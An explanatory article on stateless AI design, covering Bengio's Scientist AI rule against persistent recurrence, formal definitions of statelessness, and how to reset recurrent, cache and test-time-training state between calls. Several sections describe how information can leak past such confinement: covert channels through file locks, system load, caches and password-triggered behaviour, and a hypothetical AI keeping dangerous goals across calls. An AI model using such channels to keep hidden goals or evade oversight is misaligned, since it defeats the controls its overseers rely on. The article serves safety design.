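# Stateless AI design: models that carry no information from one query to the next

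## Models, calls and the places where information can be kept

A stateless AI model answers each question using only that question and the numbers fixed in the model during training, so nothing anyone asked earlier affects the answer. Programmers have long used "stateless" to describe servers that keep no record of a client between requests, and the large language models underlying products such as ChatGPT and Claude mostly work this way. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and a dozen colleagues made statelessness a safety rule. They reasoned that an AI system with dangerous aims of its own would need somewhere to keep them, and that a model without memory between questions has no such place.

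Suppose a chemist asks a model how likely a certain compound is to dissolve in water. A stranger then asks the same model for a poem, and the chemist opens a new window and repeats the first question word for word. If the model is stateless, neither earlier query affects the third answer, and any particular answer is exactly as probable as it was the first time. For the poem to matter, something must have changed between the first query and the third, and the change must have reached the model.

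### What happens in a call

A *call* is one query to a model and all the computation that goes into answering it. The *query* is the whole input, including the chemist's question, any instructions the operator puts in front of it, any earlier conversation and any attached documents. Software splits this text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model puts them through many layers of arithmetic. The fixed numbers in that arithmetic, often billions of them, are the *weights*. As Lin explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A separate step picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer ends or hits a length limit.

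Because of the random draw, the chemist may get two differently worded answers from a model that has carried nothing over, so the comparison has to be between probabilities rather than texts.

A good deal of information carries forward within a call. Each token the model produces becomes input for the next, and many current models write out their reasoning before the answer. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for programmers building on its Claude models, includes a small example. The call asks a multiple-choice question about the Latin word for ant, and the answer is the single letter C, but the call uses 32 output tokens because the reasoning comes first. A stateless model can therefore work through a long argument within a call, but it can continue that argument in a later call only if someone includes it in the input.

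### Where information can sit

The weights are the most obvious place where information can be kept. Training leaves in them what Lin describes as a lossy compression of the training data, and every call to the same model shares them. They last as long as that version of the model does and change only if the developer trains it further, so neither the chemist's query nor the stranger's changes them. Lin takes "stateless", when people apply it to chat assistants, to mean only that queries leave the weights unchanged. Bengio's rule requires more, since a system with frozen weights can still keep notes elsewhere.

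The *activations*, at the other extreme, are the intermediate results of the model's arithmetic. The model computes them during a call and needs them only until the answer is complete, usually for seconds or minutes. They include the key-value states, numbers that the model computes for each token and uses to refer back to it when processing later tokens. Some designs use a *recurrent state*, a running value that the model updates at every step. Both kinds are compatible with statelessness if the software discards them before the next call.

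The query also lasts for only one call. It differs from the other items on the list because a stateless model is allowed to depend on it completely. The query can contain anything, including the text of the previous answer.

Information can also be kept in caches, which companies use to avoid repeating the expensive computation of key-value states. According to OpenAI's guide to prompt caching, the company's servers save the states for the start of a query and reuse them when a later query begins with exactly the same tokens. At OpenAI's usual rates, processing the same long opening in ten requests costs about 2.15 times as much as processing it once, compared with ten times as much without caching. On newer models, a saved entry stays usable for at least 30 minutes, or 12 hours for customers who pay a higher rate to store it. On older models, entries last from a few minutes to a day. Anthropic's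 *Prompt caching* lists lifetimes of five minutes and one hour, after which the company deletes the entry.

OpenAI's newer models cache nothing shorter than 1,024 tokens, so the chemist's one-line question would not be cached on its own, but it could be if it followed a long set of instructions. In principle, caching only saves computation, because the stored values are the ones the model would have computed anyway. But one call writes the cache and another uses it, so an error in the cache could carry information between them.

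Information can also be kept outside the model, in files and databases. Any deployed model is surrounded by a *scaffold*, ordinary program code that puts queries together, calls the model and decides what to do with the output. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code a "harness" and defines an agentic language model as the model plus its harness. The scaffold can store whatever its programmers like. *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises* (2026) describes a business system with three separate stores. The first holds the conversation history, so that a run can resume after a crash. The second is a short-lived cache that holds the results of looking up which tools are available. The third is a long-term memory that is tied to the caller's identity and persists across runs and even across applications.

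How long such records last depends on the provider's policy. According to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, the company saves each response for 30 days by default, though customers can turn this off. The 30-day limit does not apply to its "conversation objects", which are durable records of an exchange. In a comparable Anthropic service, now in beta, a conversation expires five minutes after the last request and is deleted within an hour of its last use.

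No retention policy covers an output once it reaches the outside world. The chemist may copy the solubility estimate into a notebook and paste it into a query months later. The stranger may publish the poem on a web page, and a search tool may fetch that page and add the text to somebody else's query. If a developer collects the page for the next round of training, a trace of the old call ends up in the weights of a new model.

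### Why a chat assistant seems to remember

Most people encounter language models in a chat window, where the model seems to remember the conversation. A chemist can ask about a compound, follow up with "and in ethanol?", and get an answer about the right compound. This works because the product sends the earlier conversation again along with the new question; the model's weights don't change. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) describes this as the usual arrangement: most chat systems are stateless between turns, the transcript is the only memory, and the amount of text sent to the model grows with the conversation.

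In an example from Anthropic's guide for programmers, the first request contains only the greeting "Hello, Claude" and comes to 12 input tokens. The second contains the greeting, the model's reply and a new question about language models, and comes to 30. The guide also notes that the earlier replies need not have come from Claude, since programmers can write them themselves. An invented reply works as well as a real one, which shows that the memory of the conversation is in the text of the request.

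OpenAI describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless", but it also offers to keep the transcript on its own servers, so that the customer sends only an identifier and the new message. This moves storage from the customer's computer to OpenAI's, but the old conversation is still part of the input to every call, and OpenAI charges for all the earlier tokens in the chain as input. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes coding assistants that similarly rebuild the whole context for every call, including tool definitions that have not changed and results that no later step will use.

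Resending the transcript preserves information only within a single conversation, so a new conversation starts from nothing. *CALMem* (2026) gives the example of a user who has spent three sessions debugging a complicated system and must explain it all again at the start of the fourth. Products address this by keeping notes. The CALMem software searches past exchanges and a store of saved facts. Retrieving the relevant history takes roughly 750 tokens a turn, far fewer than resending the entire history would. The business system with three stores has an instructions file that requires the model to record what it learns, such as a workaround that succeeded, so the next run doesn't have to rediscover it.

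*From Prompt to Harness* (2026) describes the order of events in such a system. The program takes the new input, selects relevant history or stored memory, loads the descriptions of the available tools and assembles the query. The model responds, the program carries out any valid tool calls in the response, and these two steps repeat until a response contains no tool calls or the program reaches a stopping condition. The program then saves a record. All storage and retrieval of memory therefore happens before and after the model's part. Van Duijn and colleagues make the same point in a section title, "LLMs are Memory-less Functions".

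If the chemist repeats the question to an assistant that keeps such notes, the product adds a line saying that this user asked about the same compound earlier today, and the answer may well differ. The model is still stateless, because it received a different query, but the assistant as a whole is not. Lin finds that some people wrongly treat the assistant as a diary that learns from every chat, while others wrongly insist that each reply is produced in isolation. Lin advises asking where a given product stores information and how it reuses it, which is also a useful question for safety.

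### The Scientist AI and its rule

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called the Scientist AI as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act in pursuit of goals. The design has two parts. A *world model* takes in observations and generates theories about what causes what, with a probability for each theory. A question-answering part, called the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is right, given all those theories. The chemist would get a number from it, perhaps 0.9, instead of the paragraph a chatbot would produce.

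LawZero, Bengio's research organisation, is still building the Scientist AI. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's plain-language overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a neutral "estimator" of probabilities and a "generator" that proposes hypotheses and arguments for the estimator to judge. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more mathematical account. It calls the part that returns probabilities the *Predictor* and keeps the requirement that no writable memory persist from one query to the next.

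The rule appears in Section 3.7.5 of the 2025 paper, "No persistent internal or external recurrence". The output should depend only on the present query, so that the system is a "fresh instance" each time. Two calls with identical queries should give the same result. If the system uses a recurrent mechanism to process a long input, that mechanism resets at the start of every query, and no memory survives from previous calls. Bengio and colleagues propose this rule because an agent typically holds its goals, and its picture of itself and its situation, in a persistent internal state.

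The word "external" in the heading extends the rule beyond the model. The authors observe that anyone who wanted to turn the Scientist AI into an agent could feed its outputs and new observations into the next query, so that the system would update its knowledge from call to call. They want to avoid this, at least when the purpose is purely non-agentic.

Statelessness affects some of the places where information can be kept more than others. The weights and the current query stay as they are. Activations must be cleared at the end of each call, along with anything in a cache that could alter a later answer. The model's design cannot control information kept in files around the model or in the wider world, because a person can always paste an earlier answer into a new query. There, the rule applies to the people who write or use the scaffold.

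Requiring identical results also goes further than requiring no memory. A chatbot with no memory will fail the requirement if it picks its tokens at random. A system that returns a probability can fail it too. In the 2026 design, the Predictor can average over randomly sampled explanations before it answers, so the probability may differ between identical queries.

Can a real system meet the rule while serving many users at once on shared machines, with caches designed to reuse earlier work? If it can, how much safer does that make it? Forgetting between calls might prevent a model from keeping a goal, but it might make little difference if the model can find the same goal in its weights, the query or the world at the start of each call.

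## What it means for a model to be stateless

An engineer checking a system against Bengio's rule needs a condition that the system either passes or fails. "No memory between calls" is too vague because it leaves unclear whether a model may use random numbers, read a clock, or write a log that no later call reads.

### The condition

Computer scientists describe a system with memory as a machine that takes a query together with a stored state and produces an output together with a new state:

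(query, state) → (output, new state)

A ticket dispenser at a shop counter has state, which is the last number it printed. Every press of the button is the same query, but each press prints the next number and stores it for next time. If the stored state makes no difference to a machine's output, the output depends only on the query, and the machine is stateless.

Language models usually choose their words at random, so the exact condition has to concern probabilities. Let the *history* be the full list of earlier calls, with their queries and outputs. A model is stateless if

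P(output | query, history) = P(output | query)

for every query, every output and every history. In other words, someone who knows the query can predict the output no better after reading the record of earlier calls. The weights do not appear in the equation because they stay the same throughout.

The history has to include earlier outputs as well as earlier queries. Suppose a program tosses a coin on its first call, stores the result, and returns it on that call and every later one. Anyone who has seen one answer can predict the rest, but knowing only the queries doesn't help, so a check that ignored earlier outputs would wrongly classify the program as stateless.

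The condition must also hold for "every history". A model fails it if it behaves identically after a million ordinary conversations but differently after one that contained a certain password, even though testing it only in normal use would not reveal the difference.

Bengio and colleagues make statelessness part of how they define a Predictor. Definition 3.19 of the 2026 paper starts from a fixed family of queries of limited length. Each query is a pair (x, y), where y is a statement and x is the context in which to judge it. For the chemist, y might be "this compound dissolves in water" and x a description of the compound and the temperature. A Predictor Q is a "stateless" function that assigns each pair a number Q(y | x) strictly between 0 and 1, written in binary to a precision of B bits. According to a footnote, "stateless" means that the output "depends only on the current query (x,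 y)" and that Q has "no writable memory that persists across query evaluations", so earlier queries cannot affect the output.

The footnote sets one condition on how a system behaves and another on how it is built, and a system can meet one without the other. A program that logs every query but never reads the log behaves statelessly, even though it has writable memory. The ban on writable memory is easier to check, because an engineer who finds no such memory doesn't have to work out what it might affect. Taken literally, though, the ban also excludes harmless stores, such as a cache that always returns exactly what the model would have computed.

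The definition applies only to the Predictor, and the software around it may keep records. In the same paper, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much more likely some harm would become if the system released an answer. The context for that estimate can include past queries. The Predictor remains stateless because it receives them as part of the current query.

### Stateless and deterministic

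The 2025 version of the rule requires two identical calls to give the same result. Bengio and colleagues' reason is that no recurrent state carries information over from earlier queries. The lack of such state isn't quite enough, since a die has no memory and still gives different results. The system must also be *deterministic*, meaning that it gives exactly the same output whenever all its inputs, including any stored state, are the same. Four small systems show that statelessness and determinism are independent.

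| System | Three answers to the same query | Stateless? | Deterministic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed table of capital cities | Paris, Paris, Paris | Yes | Yes |
| A fair die, rolled afresh for each call | 4, 1, 4 | Yes | No |
| A counter that starts at zero and adds one per call | 1, 2, 3 | No | Yes |
| A coin whose chance of heads rises by one percentage point per toss | Heads, tails, heads | No | No |

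If an engineer sends the same query twice and gets different answers, the system could be stateless but random, like a die, or it could carry information between queries, like a counter. Restarting it several times helps to tell which, because a counter produces 1, 2, 3 after every restart and a die does not. Identical answers do little to prove that a model is stateless, since a model that changes its behavior after someone uses a password also repeats its answers until then.

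A system always gives the same answer to the same query, regardless of its history of earlier queries, only if it is both stateless and deterministic. If the query alone determines the answer, neither chance nor history can change it. Conversely, a deterministic system that starts from a fixed state has only one possible answer to a query after any given history, and if the system is also stateless, that answer is the same after every history.

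Bengio's argument about hidden goals requires statelessness but not determinism, because random numbers drawn afresh for each query carry no information to the next. Determinism is mainly useful for checking that a system is stateless. If a deterministic system gives two different answers to the same query, that is evidence of state. Detecting state in a random system requires repeating the query many times and comparing the answers statistically.

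The 2026 paper is ambiguous about whether the Predictor is deterministic. A mathematical function has one value for each input, so a strict reading of Definition 3.19 makes the Predictor deterministic. But Bengio and colleagues also write Q(y | x) for the average over randomly sampled explanations. If estimates from single explanations have a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 25 independent ones has a standard deviation of 0.02, so the chemist might get 0.89 on one call and 0.92 on the next. A Predictor that draws fresh samples each time is stateless in the sense of the equation, but its answer is not a function of the query. Rounding in the arithmetic can also make answers vary on real hardware, even without deliberate sampling.

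### Random numbers and clocks

Even "fresh" random samples can carry information from one call to the next, because computers usually make random numbers by arithmetic. A pseudorandom generator stores a number and transforms it at every draw. For example, a toy generator might multiply the stored number by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 1, it produces 8, 11, 10, 5 and so on. Suppose the generator keeps running between calls and the chemist's call first draws 10. Anyone who knows the rule and the starting number can work out that earlier calls made 2 draws, or 18, or 34 and so on, because the sequence repeats every 16 draws.

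Such a generator is state, because earlier calls change the stored number and that number affects later outputs. Whether the equation holds is less clear, because it depends on what the observer knows. The outputs of a well-designed generator are practically indistinguishable from real dice rolls, and the history doesn't help predict the next one, unless the observer knows the starting number, in which case the history determines it. For a safety rule, the stricter interpretation seems right, because the number is inside the system whether or not outsiders can read it. The software can easily fix this by restarting the generator for each call with a starting number taken from a physical source of noise, or with one computed from the query, which also makes the system deterministic.

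If the scaffold adds the time to each query, the chemist's two questions are no longer identical, because one is marked 10:02 and the other 10:17. Different answers are then not evidence of memory. If the model instead reads the computer's clock during the call, the equation can fail, even though the clock isn't state in the sense used here, since earlier calls don't change it. An observer can infer from a long record of calls that the hour is probably later, which helps predict an output that depends on the time. Putting the time in the query removes this problem.

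The condition restricts only information that reaches the output by some route other than the query. It therefore also allows a serial number in the query, such as "request 4,017 today", even though the number reveals how many calls came before. Even an accurate timestamp can carry a little information about earlier calls, because a slow call may delay the next one.

### Measuring a leak in bits

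Information theory can measure how far a real system falls short of being stateless. The leakage of a call is the *mutual information* between its output and the history, given the query. This is how much, on average, reading the output reduces uncertainty about the history for an observer who already knows the query. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one fair coin toss.

Suppose the only open question is whether the stranger asked for a poem before the chemist's call, and both histories are equally likely. The model answers the chemist "yes" with probability 0.9 if there was a poem and 0.1 if there was not. Before seeing the answer, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the poem. Afterwards the odds are 9 to 1 one way or the other, and the remaining uncertainty is

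−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The answer has therefore leaked about 0.53 bits. A stateless model would answer "yes" with the same probability in both cases and leak nothing.

If the stored fact stays the same and the model draws each answer independently, two answers together reveal about 0.74 bits, less than twice what one answer reveals, and no number of answers can reveal more than the 1 bit stored. But if earlier calls can rewrite the state before each new answer, each answer can carry a new message. With suitable coding, a long series of such calls carries close to 0.53 bits per call with very few errors.

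Much weaker effects still add up over many calls. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, each call leaks about 0.0003 bits, so sending one bit reliably takes roughly 3,500 calls. A busy service might handle that many in a few minutes.

The average leakage can also hide a rare trigger. Suppose only one history in a hundred contains the password, and it shifts the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.1. The shift is as large as before, but the average leakage falls to about 0.025 bits because an observer was already nearly certain that the history didn't contain the password. An engineer worried about deliberate triggers should therefore also look for the largest change in probability that any history can cause, which here is 0.8.

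The form of a model's output limits how much stored information one call can reveal. A Predictor that returns a probability to 8 binary places can leak at most 8 bits per call, however much it has stored, while a chatbot's page of prose can leak thousands. A system may still store far more than one output can reveal and release it over many calls.

### The memoryless service

Computer security had a use for memoryless programs half a century before the Scientist AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it will not pass the data to the program's owner. The first possible leak on Lampson's list is a program with memory, which can store the data and hand it over when the owner next calls the program.

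Lampson concluded that a confined program "must be memoryless", meaning that it cannot keep information within itself from one call to the next. Most systems of the time made this easy to enforce. In the programming language ALGOL, a procedure was memoryless if it had no "own" variables, which keep their values between calls, and referred to no global variables, which other parts of the program share.

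Most of the note deals with how a memoryless program can still leak data. It can write to a file, send a message, or encode data in the bill for its services, since the program's owner gets a copy. A strict format for bills cuts the leak through them to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes more far-reaching measures.

A program that may only read files can still send data if the operating system refuses to let one program write to a file while another is reading it. The service opens a file to signal 1 and leaves it closed to signal 0. A second program tries to open the same file for writing and checks whether the attempt fails. Two more files, used in the same way, let the sender signal that a bit is ready and the receiver signal that it has arrived. In Lampson's last example, the service varies the load it puts on the machine while another program watches for slowdowns.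 This channel is noisy, but Lampson observed that good coding can get a message through as long as the effect isn't zero. The calculation with 0.51 and 0.49 is an example.

Isolating the program from all others would stop these leaks, but Lampson called that rule impractical. The alternative was to confine every untrusted program that the service calls and to let the customer determine in advance what goes into the bill and the system load. Where this is too burdensome, a customer who can tolerate some leakage can accept a limit on its rate instead.

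Lampson's customer worries about secrets reaching the program's owner, while Bengio worries about goals or plans reaching the model's own later calls. In both cases, the information can travel by much the same paths. Removing the program's internal memory is the easy part, but information can still pass through shared files and shared hardware. Lampson also treated confinement as a constraint on how a program runs, not as a property of the program. The same is true of statelessness, since the same weights can run statelessly on one company's servers and with memory on another's.

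### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) mathematically defines noninterference, a computer security property that covers this kind of requirement. The paper models a computer using one function that gives the next state after a user issues a command and another that gives what each user sees in each state. Group G is *noninterfering* with group H if deleting all of G's commands from any sequence of commands never changes what H's members see. In the example of the chemist and the stranger, deleting the request for a poem must leave the chemist's second answer unchanged.

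The restatement by Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, is closer to the language of calls. A machine starts in state s₀, and a sequence of actions α takes it to the state run(s₀, α). Someone then performs an action a and observes the output. Rushby compares this last action to an experiment for learning something about α. The machine is secure if, for every α and a,

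output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α)), a)

where purge(α) is the same sequence without the actions that must not affect the observer.

For a stateless model, no earlier call may affect the current one, so the purge deletes the whole sequence. The right-hand side becomes output(s₀, a), the output of a machine that has just been switched on. This expresses the 2025 rule's "fresh instance" in symbols. Rushby's machine contains no randomness, so the equation also requires the model to be deterministic. Requiring equal output probabilities instead of equal outputs gives the condition for statelessness alone.

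A product that keeps a separate memory for each customer can satisfy noninterference between customers, meaning that one customer's queries never affect the answers another receives. The product is not stateless, because a customer's earlier queries still affect the answers to their later ones. Strong privacy between customers is therefore no evidence that a model starts afresh with each query, and a goal could persist within one customer's account.

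Nobody can test every possible history, but Goguen and Meseguer also found a way to check single steps instead. Rushby presents it as the "unwinding theorem". The engineer first sorts the machine's states into groups whose members should look the same to a later observer. Two checks are then enough to show that a deterministic system is stateless: states in the same group must give the same output to every query, and each call must end in the group where it began. By induction, the machine's state after any number of calls looks like the starting state. A model may therefore hold anything in working memory during a call, as long as it leaves behind nothing that could alter a later answer.

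### New versions and locked algorithms

The condition assumes fixed weights, but developers replace models regularly. If a new version is released overnight, the chemist may get a different answer in the morning without any earlier call causing the change. Each version can still be stateless by itself. But if the developer trained the new version on records of old calls, information from those calls has reached later outputs through the weights. Bengio and colleagues allow a controlled form of this, in which observations made after deployment may enter a larger dataset for a later training run. Definition 3.19 applies separately to the Predictor that each run produces.

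*Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines memory more broadly, as any persistent state that is written during training or use, can be read later, and steadily influences the system's outputs. By that definition, every trained model has memory, because its weights count. Whether weights count as state in the narrower sense depends on who changes them. They don't if only the developer does, but they do if the model adjusts them after every call. A model that retrains itself every night on the day's queries is stateless within each day but stateful from one day to the next.

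Regulators of medical software have had to deal with this range of cases. Slides by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in FDLI's *The Unique Regulatory Legal and Practical Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) show a spectrum from "locked" algorithms that people update occasionally to continuously adaptive algorithms that computers update frequently. The law firm Covington's *FDA Outlines Proposed Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Software* (2019) explains that a locked algorithm gives the same result each time for the same input and does not learn or evolve with use. In the terms used here, it is both stateless and deterministic, like the table of capital cities.

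All the AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by April 2019 used locked algorithms, according to the law firm Covington. *To Be or Not to Be, That Is the Question*, a note from the law firm Akin Gump, gives as examples a device that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and one that alerts doctors to a possible stroke. An adaptive algorithm, by contrast, may give a different output for the same inputs after it changes.

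Locking matters to a regulator because a device's measured error rate describes the device in use only if the device stays as it was during the test. The FDA's slides show a developer choosing a model, fixing it and measuring its performance on independent data. Strictly, statelessness would be enough to keep the measured rate applicable, because a fixed model has a stable error rate on a given mix of patients even if its outputs are partly random. The error rate of a model that drifts with use may change.

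The FDA's 2019 discussion paper notes that, under existing rules, a change to medical software may require a new submission if it introduces a risk of significant harm, alters a safeguard against such harm or significantly affects clinical performance. Software that learns could trigger these rules repeatedly, and the agency proposed reviewing a plan for future changes in advance. Congress put such plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024. A manufacturer with an approved plan can make the changes described in it without a new application for each one. A device may therefore stay locked between updates and still learn from experience over its lifetime, as a series of stateless Predictors could.

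## Resetting recurrent components at the start of each call

A medical device whose weights never change can still let one patient's data affect the next patient's result. It may contain a recurrent network, which keeps a running value as it processes its input. Unless the code clears that value between patients, the second patient's reading starts from the value left by the first. Bengio's rule therefore requires a reset at the start of every query. The rule does not list what an engineer has to reset, and in current designs the running value can be stored in several places at once or can itself be a set of weights.

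### A recurrence worked by hand

A recurrent network takes its input one item at a time. If xₜ is the item at step t and hₜ is the recurrent state after that step, then

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where f is arithmetic that training has fixed. The state is all that the network retains of the earlier items, however many there were. The formula also needs a starting value, h₀, which comes before any item in the query. Reinitialisation means using the same h₀ for every call.

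Take a network whose state is a single number, with the rule

hₜ = 0.5 hₜ₋₁ + xₜ

and let its answer be the final state. On the query (1, 2), starting from h₀ = 0, the state goes to 0.5 × 0 + 1 = 1 and then to 0.5 × 1 + 2 = 2.5. Now the same query arrives again, and the software does not reset the state. The second call starts from 2.5, so the state goes to 2.25 and then to 3.125. Neither the query nor the weights have changed, but the answer has. A third call would give about 3.28, and further repeats creep towards 3⅓.

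Each two-item call multiplies its starting state h₀ by 0.25. The 2.5 left over from the first call therefore adds 0.625 to the second answer, about 0.156 to the third and 0.039 to the fourth. After k more calls the contribution is 2.5 × 0.25ᵏ, which approaches zero but never reaches it. Resetting h₀ to 0 removes the contribution immediately, and the answer is 2.5 again.

An outsider who knows the weights and the second query can use such a trace to work out that the earlier call ended at 2.5, by subtracting 2.5 from 3.125 and dividing by 0.25. This doesn't uniquely identify the earlier query, since (3, 1) also ends at 2.5, but it rules out almost all others.

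Letting the trace fade is not a reliable substitute for the reset. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a small enough trace eventually vanishes, but how long this takes depends on the multiplier. The multiplier of 0.5 was chosen for easy arithmetic. At 0.999, a trace takes about 700 steps to halve. At 1, it never fades, and repeated calls with (1, 2) return 3, 6, 9 and so on.

The same analysis carries over to large models. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, write the recurrence of Mamba, a well-known family of recurrent language models, as

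hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

where the state is now a long list of numbers and Aₜ and Bₜ are matrices. Multiplying this out splits the final state into terms that come from the present query and one extra term,

Aₜ Aₜ₋₁ ⋯ A₁ h₀.

If h₀ is left over from an earlier call, this term contains everything that call contributes to the state. In the example, it was 0.5 × 0.5 × 2.5. Many of these models compute Aₜ from the input, so how long that contribution lasts can depend on what the next query contains.

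Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also measured how much old material affects real models. They ran a model on a whole text, ran it again with the beginning cut off, and compared the two sets of probabilities for the next token. Their measure is half the sum of the absolute differences over all possible tokens, which ranges from 0 (the beginning has no effect) to 1. On texts of 8,192 tokens, four times the training length, a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion weights still depended heavily on the first tokens. A model that is never reset processes earlier calls as the beginning of one long text, so this result suggests that even the oldest calls can strongly affect its output.

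### What to clear in each design

*Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues nearly fifty designs with some form of memory. It distinguishes "offline" memory, which changes only during training, from "online" memory, which can change during use. This distinction is useful to an engineer looking for state. Offline memory, such as a lookup table filled in during training, needs no reset because, like ordinary weights, it stays fixed during use.

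They class Mamba as long-term memory and an ordinary transformer's store as short-term, because Mamba compresses a very long text into a state of fixed size. These labels could also mislead, since whether the values survive into the next call depends on the software that runs the model.

| Design | What changes during a call | What a reset involves |
|---|---|---|
| Classical recurrent network | One or more lists of numbers in each layer | Restoring the starting values |
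| Transformer | A store of keys and values that grows with each token | Emptying the store |
| Transformer-XL | Hidden values saved from the previous segment of text | Emptying the store before each query, but not before each segment |
| State-space and linear-attention models | An array of fixed size in each layer | Restoring the starting values |
| Hybrid of attention and recurrent layers | Both a growing store and fixed-size arrays | Clearing both |
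| Test-time training | Some of the weights | Restoring the values from training |
| Looped model | A hidden state, plus keys and values | Making a new starting state and emptying the store |

Classical recurrent networks are the easiest to reset, though mistakes are still possible. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, was the standard recurrent design for language before transformers. It keeps two lists of numbers per layer, and clearing only one leaves information from the previous call in the other. Keras, a popular programming library, has a "stateful" setting that turns the reset off. Each input in a batch then starts from the final state of the input at the same position in the previous batch. In a service that processes several people's queries together, this setting would pass information between customers whose queries landed in the same position in successive batches.

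A transformer has no fixed-size state, but its stored keys and values serve the same purpose while it generates text. Each token adds entries to the store, and the earlier entries do not fade. If the software left the chemist's entries in place when the stranger's request arrived, the model could refer back to the chemist's question as easily as to the stranger's own words. To prevent this, the software starts each call with an empty store, or with one that holds exactly the entries the new query would produce, as a correctly working cache does.

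Transformer-XL, a 2019 design, handles long texts by cutting them into segments. It saves each layer's hidden values from one segment for use in processing the next. Each layer can use the saved values of the layer below from one segment back, so information can carry over from as many segments back as there are layers. With 12 layers and segments of 512 tokens, anything more than about 6,000 tokens back has no effect, unlike the trace in the worked example, which only shrinks. Clearing the saved values at every segment would defeat their purpose, so the software has to distinguish a new segment of the same query from the first segment of a new query, and clear the values only when a new query begins.

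State-space models such as Mamba, and models with *linear attention*, replace the growing store with a fixed-size array. In the simplest form of linear attention, each token adds a pattern made from its key and value to the array and nothing is removed, which corresponds to the multiplier of 1. Later versions add controlled forgetting. Mamba also keeps the last few inputs to each layer for a short sliding calculation, and these need clearing too, although they affect only the first few tokens of the next call.

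Hybrid models have both a recurrent state and a key-value store. Jamba alternates state-space layers with attention layers, and several designs from 2025 and 2026 combine the two in other ways. An engineer used to transformers who empties only the key-value store leaves the recurrent state untouched. According to Zhoubian and colleagues, some of the newest hybrids add a token to the key-value store only if a measure of surprise or uncertainty crosses a threshold. Recurrent state left over from an earlier query could shift that measure and change which tokens of the new query the model stores. Another 2026 design saves snapshots of the recurrent state as it runs, and a reset has to delete those too.

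*Test-time training* blurs the line between state and weights. Models such as Titans and In-Place TTT contain a set of weights that continue to learn while the model processes a query. Suppose a layer has one such weight, w, which starts at 0, and each item v in the query triggers a training step that moves w halfway towards v:

new w = w + 0.5 (v − w) = 0.5 w + 0.5 v

On the query (2, 4), w goes to 1 and then to 2.5. This is the recurrence from the worked example, with xₜ equal to half of v. Moving w halfway to v is also one step of gradient descent, the usual training method, with error ½(v − w)² and step size 0.5.

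These adjustable weights are therefore state, even though they are called weights, and a reset restores the values they had when training ended. Some of these methods also keep a running average of earlier adjustments, which must be reset too. If the service answers several queries at once, each query needs its own copy of the adjustable weights. Otherwise, text from one query will change the weights used to answer another.

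Looped models are recurrent in a different direction. They don't step through the text one token at a time. They run the same layers over the whole input repeatedly, refining a hidden state on each pass. In the model of Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, two opening layers turn the query into an array of numbers, e. A core of four layers then computes

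sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

as many times as the user likes, and two closing layers turn the last state into probabilities for the next token. The starting state, s₀, is random.

*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) finds that accuracy typically peaks at a certain number of passes and declines sharply beyond it. Because the number of passes can change an answer, it has to be fixed or depend only on the query. If a busy service cut the number of passes to save time, other people's calls would influence the chemist's answer even after a perfect reset.

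### What to reset to

Resetting to any fixed value makes the worked example stateless. With h₀ = 4, the query (1, 2) gives 3.5 on every call. The starting value does affect accuracy, because a model works best from the kind of state it had in training.

Most recurrent language models start with a state of zero. In the state-space formula, a zero initial state is equivalent to having no earlier context, so it is the most natural reading of Bengio's "fresh instance".

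A developer can also let training choose the starting value. This learned constant is effectively another set of weights, and it satisfies the rule because no call can change it. However, it may still contain information. Starting from a non-zero state is equivalent to starting with some text already processed, so an operator could run a page of standing instructions through the model once and start every call from the resulting state. Each reset would then restore the instructions. An engineer who wants to know what a model starts with has to examine the constant as well as the code that restores it.

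Looped models often start from random numbers. Geiping and colleagues do this to encourage *path independence*, meaning that the loop ends in the same place wherever it begins. For example, in the one-number loop sᵢ = 0.5 sᵢ₋₁ + e with e = 1, a start at 0 leads to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on toward 2, while a start at 8 leads to 5, 3.5, 2.75 and so on toward 2. After 32 passes the two differ by less than two billionths. The query, represented here by e, enters again on every pass, so it determines the endpoint.

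In practice, the starting state can still affect a looped model's answer. *C-voting* (Kubo, Kamiya and colleagues, 2026) solves puzzles by running a looped model from many random starting states. For each run, it averages the probability that the model assigns to its most likely digit in each blank cell, then keeps the run with the highest average. With 4,096 starts, an existing looped model called AKOrN solved 94.4% of a set of hard Sudoku puzzles. If every start led to the same grid, the extra runs would not help.

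A fresh random start makes the model non-deterministic. Fixing the random number generator's seed, or starting number, prevents this by producing the same random-looking start on every call. But if that start is unlucky for a particular puzzle, it will be unlucky every time anyone submits that puzzle. One remedy suggested by Kubo and colleagues' method is to use the same list of several thousand seeds on every call and keep the most confident result.

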